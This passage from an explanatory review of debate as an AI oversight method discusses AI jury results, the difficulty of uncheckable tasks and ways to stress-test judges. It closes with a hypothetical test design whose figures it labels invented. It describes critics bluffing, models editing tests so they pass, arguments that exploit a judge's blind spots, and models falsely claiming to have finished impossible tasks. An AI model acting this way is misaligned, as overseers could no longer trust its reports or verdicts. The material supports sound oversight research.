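No AI jury gained significantly from the debate. When two of three Claude jurors had a false belief, their majority vote was right 12.1% of the time both before and after the debate. Increasing the panel from three jurors to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy under any method. Voudouris's condition would predict this for jurors who share a model and, in most cases, a false belief.

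The AI judges' confidence was also a less useful basis for weighting votes than people's confidence, because it followed the belief the judges had been given, whether that belief was true or false.

In discussion, the AI jurors tended to follow the majority. When a panel of three copies of Claude was free to disagree, 25.1% of jurors in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of minority jurors and 5.1% of majority jurors changed theirs. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001).

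Jurors in the minority sometimes gave up their answers even when they were right. The next table shows how often they gave up correct and incorrect answers when the panel was free to disagree.

| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Incorrect minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three jurors from different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
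| Seven jurors from different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones in panels made up of copies of Claude, but less often in mixed panels. This effect of diversity was significant for panels of seven jurors (*p* < 0.001) but not for panels of three (*p* = 0.21). In panels of three copies of Claude, the difference between correct and incorrect minorities was not significant either, so the evidence that falsehoods are more persuasive in such panels is weak.

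The benefit of a mixed panel is better established. Discussion changed accuracy by 8.9 points more in seven-juror mixed panels than in panels of seven Claude copies (*p* < 0.001). With three jurors, the difference was 4.1 points and not significant (*p* = 0.14). Because the mixed panels differed in both models and personas, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers also did not test voting in mixed panels, the closest AI equivalent of what Voudouris proposes.

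None of the debaters had trained against a jury. They also argued for fixed statements, so they could not look for questions that most jurors get wrong. A debater trained against a three-member jury needs only two votes, and could learn to win one juror with jargon and another with a false intuition. A jury's accuracy before such training could therefore overstate its accuracy afterwards, as a single judge's can.

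## What would show that debate works where answers cannot be checked?

The jury experiments, like nearly all the others, used questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Developers want to use debate on questions without an answer key, such as whether a summary of a very long document is fair, or what to conclude from an open-ended research project. Li and colleagues point out that automatic checks can fail even in software, where models sometimes edit the tests so that they always pass. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) separates two problems, training a model to do something people cannot do themselves and then checking that it has learned to do it. Kenton and colleagues, whose training runs covered only mathematics, call transfer to such tasks the most critical open question.

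### Why mathematics may be the easy case

A critic of a mathematical solution can point to a false line, and the judge can often confirm the mistake by working it out. The judge in the Gemini experiments could solve two-thirds of the problems alone. Kenton and colleagues warn that where there is no objective answer, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible or flattering one. Their proposer could also earn reward honestly, because solving the problem was probably less work than fooling the judge, whereas a convincing research plan may be far easier to write than a correct one.

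*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* gives two more reasons for doubt. An experienced researcher may know that a project will fail because she has seen many like it, but have no step-by-step argument for why. A debater can also use a word in two senses. For example, it might call a model "honest" in one part of an argument because it passes certain tests, and in another because it never hides anything. A judge who reads only one part won't notice the switch. Mathematicians are harder to mislead this way because they agree on their definitions.

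In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is also fuzzy, but it is easy to supervise because people do it reliably. Their main example of a hard-to-supervise task is using AI agents to research whether the next AI system is safe. Training such agents on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

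Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, and reviewers would notice 80 of them. Training removes 76 of those 80 and none of the other 20. Reviewers now find four errors and conclude that the reports are 95% better, but 24 errors remain, and reviewers can't see 20 of them. A critic could point out those 20, but if the judge doesn't believe the explanation, the critic gets no reward and will learn to raise something else.

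Some errors lie in how evidence is combined rather than in any single step. Suppose a reviewer thinks the next system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then reads ten papers that each provide two-to-one evidence that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds that it is safe rise to 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰). If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption about how models work, together they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the odds nearer 2 to 1. Every paper may be correct, so a critic has no false step to expose. The critic can attack the shared assumption, but then the judge has to make another fuzzy judgement about how much that assumption matters. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine evidence of this kind.

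### Good proposals, accurate verdicts or honest debaters?

What counts as success depends on what developers need from debate. On one view, only the proposals matter, because developers use the proposer's opening answer and discard the rest. In both mathematics studies, the proposals improved while the critic bluffed, so a requirement that critics be honest would have ruled out two methods that worked. On this view, accurate verdicts matter only as a means to better proposals, and proposals can improve even while verdicts get worse.

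The proposer and critic in the Gemini runs were a single model with different instructions. A model that has learned to bluff as a critic might also bluff when it answers questions or does other work. Kenton and colleagues cite research in which reward hacking led to emergent misalignment, where a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. They did not test their own model for this. Training the critic as a separate model would reduce the risk but double the memory needed.

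Falling judge accuracy can also eventually ruin the proposals, once the judge accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. Without an answer key, nobody would notice that accuracy was approaching that point.

The judge's verdicts matter directly if debate continues after training. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, developers keep running debates and retraining the model while it is in use, and they accept a finished research paper only if it survives several debates without losing any. If each false paper had an independent 10% chance of surviving each debate, only one in 100,000 would survive five. But a false paper that relies on a mistake the judge always makes would survive all five.

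Proposal quality is therefore the right measure of whether training has helped so far, but it can't show whether more training is safe or whether the model is honest outside the debate. Developers need the judge's two error rates to assess safety and a separate test, outside the debate, to assess honesty there. A critic's bluffing is tolerable if it doesn't worsen the error rates or make the model less honest elsewhere.

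### Borrowing an answer key

The simplest test hides known answers from the judge during training and then checks the proposals against them, as both mathematics studies did. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* applied the same idea to verdicts on specialist facts. Its debaters had no hidden text to quote from, so their only advantage over the judges was greater capability. The weakness of this test is that it uses questions people can already check, and a judge may do well on those for reasons that don't apply to questions people can't check.

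Experts can grade work on tasks with less clear-cut answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) builds a research programme around this idea, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts, who can't do the task or supervise the model without help, and experts, who can do both. The non-experts supervise the model using debate or another method, without consulting the experts, who grade the results at the end. Researchers then improve the method and try again. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which studies software development, measures success by how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision.

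The experts may share the non-experts' mistakes. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, so a panel of them would have marked the right answer as wrong. Irving and colleagues wanted to test debate with biased judges on moral questions, where people would dispute even the choice of experts.

A sandwiching experiment can also succeed for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve. Researchers should therefore test the non-experts and the model separately, and credit the method only if the two together do better than either alone.

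Later evidence can replace the experts' opinion. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after the model's training data ends, so that researchers know the outcome but the data doesn't include it. Developers can also collect predictions and wait for the results. But later evidence is likely to settle mainly the clearer questions, and developers can't wait years for each reward during training. In safety research, the later evidence may be harm caused by a badly assessed system.

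### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team hide errors in a set of research papers while another tries to find them with AI help. For debate, researchers could give the judge some papers with one planted error and others with none, and compare how often she rejects each kind. The untouched papers are essential because a critic that attacks everything would catch every planted error.

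Planted errors resemble the mistakes that people can imagine, and an AI agent may make different ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.

Researchers can also plant flaws in the judge. *Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* did this in the word game Codenames by simulating overseers with various flaws. Different oversight techniques fully made up for different flaws, and the model performed about as well as one trained by a sound overseer, though this took more computing power. Unlike these experimenters, developers with real judges do not know what the flaws are.

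In a more aggressive test, researchers freeze the critic and the judge, then train a new proposer to defend answers they know are wrong, rewarding it whenever the judge accepts one. If the proposer learns to win often, it has found falsehoods that ordinary training might find later. The frozen critic can't adapt, so researchers should then train it on these debates and see whether it learns to refute the proposer's arguments.

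Failing to find a false answer that wins is weaker evidence than finding one, because the search may have been too short or the model may have avoided its best arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* proposes a check related to the second possibility. Developers freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that suggests she had not been avoiding better strategies during training.

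One version of this search can be run without knowing the correct answers. Researchers train two proposers to win the judge's approval while giving contradictory answers to the same questions. If the judge accepts each proposer's answers 80% of the time, she must accept both answers on at least 60% of questions, and therefore at least one false answer on each of those questions. But if the proposers fail, that doesn't show the judge is accurate, because she may consistently favour the same wrong answer to a question.

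Developers should also check how well judges answer the small questions that decide debates between trained models. They could sample several hundred of these questions and compare the judge's answers with those of experts who have plenty of time, as Irving suggested, but the sample would go out of date as the debaters change. Some of the questions will also be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about another model, and experts may disagree about those.

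### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Developers could train a model on tasks they can check and hope that it does as well on tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model may learn only what those tests reward. Developers also can't measure how well the skill has carried over if they can't grade the new task.

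Researchers can test smaller steps toward questions that nobody can check. They could train a model through debate on mathematics, then test it on research questions graded by experts, keeping those grades out of training. Success would show that the benefit carries over to one new subject, but we would still have to extrapolate to questions that no expert can grade. Failure would be more informative, because a method that fails on questions experts can grade is unlikely to work on harder ones.

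### One test in full

The following design tests debate on research conclusions. The numbers of projects and all the results are invented.

1. Researchers collect 2,400 research projects, all newer than the model's training data. They use 2,000 for training and keep 400 whose main question later studies have settled. For each project, the proposer reads the methods and data and writes a conclusion.
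2. They train copies of one model in four ways: on a weak judge's verdicts alone, with a critic that learns alongside the proposer, with a critic that never changes, and on experts' grades. They use the same learning rate and the same number of updates to the proposer each time, and repeat every run.
3. They fix the length of training in advance and use the final model, whether or not an earlier version did better.
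4. Experts who know the later studies grade the conclusions on the 400 projects, without knowing which method produced them.
5. The researchers freeze the judge and the trained critic and train a new proposer to defend wrong conclusions. They then let the critic learn to respond and count how many wrong conclusions the judge still accepts.
6. They give the final model impossible coding tasks, outside any debate, and count how often it claims to have finished. Bowkis and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 did so in 29% of samples.

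| Result | Counts for debate | Counts against debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusions after training on verdicts alone | 52% | 52% |
| Correct conclusions after training with a learning critic | 62% | 53% |
| Correct conclusions after training on experts' grades | 70% | 70% |
| Correct conclusions the judge accepts | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong conclusions the judge accepts after step 5 | 40% | 75% |
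| False claims of success (30% before training) | 28% | 45% |

In the favourable case, debate closes 56% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on experts' grades (10 of 18 points). With 400 projects, the 95% confidence interval for that gain is about 3 to 17 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Even the most persuasive falsehoods still lose more often than the truth. In the unfavourable case, the gain is one point, which could easily be due to chance, and the judge accepts well-defended falsehoods more often than correct conclusions, so further training would reward lying.

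A mixed result would still be useful. If the conclusions improved but false claims of success rose to 45%, developers could train the critic as a separate model and repeat step 6. If the conclusions improved but step 5 found an exploit in the judge, the training run probably ended before the proposer discovered it, and a longer run would be risky. If the fixed critic worked as well as the learning one, developers could get the benefit of criticism without teaching any model to bluff.

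Researchers could repeat the test with weaker judges to learn something about questions too hard for the experts. If debate recovered 56% of the gap with the original judge, then 54% and 51% with two weaker ones, its benefit would depend little on how far the debaters outmatch the judge. If the figures were 56%, 35% and 10%, the benefit would probably disappear before the debaters surpassed the experts. At least one set of judges should be people. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, and that people overseeing a far more capable system may fail in different ways.
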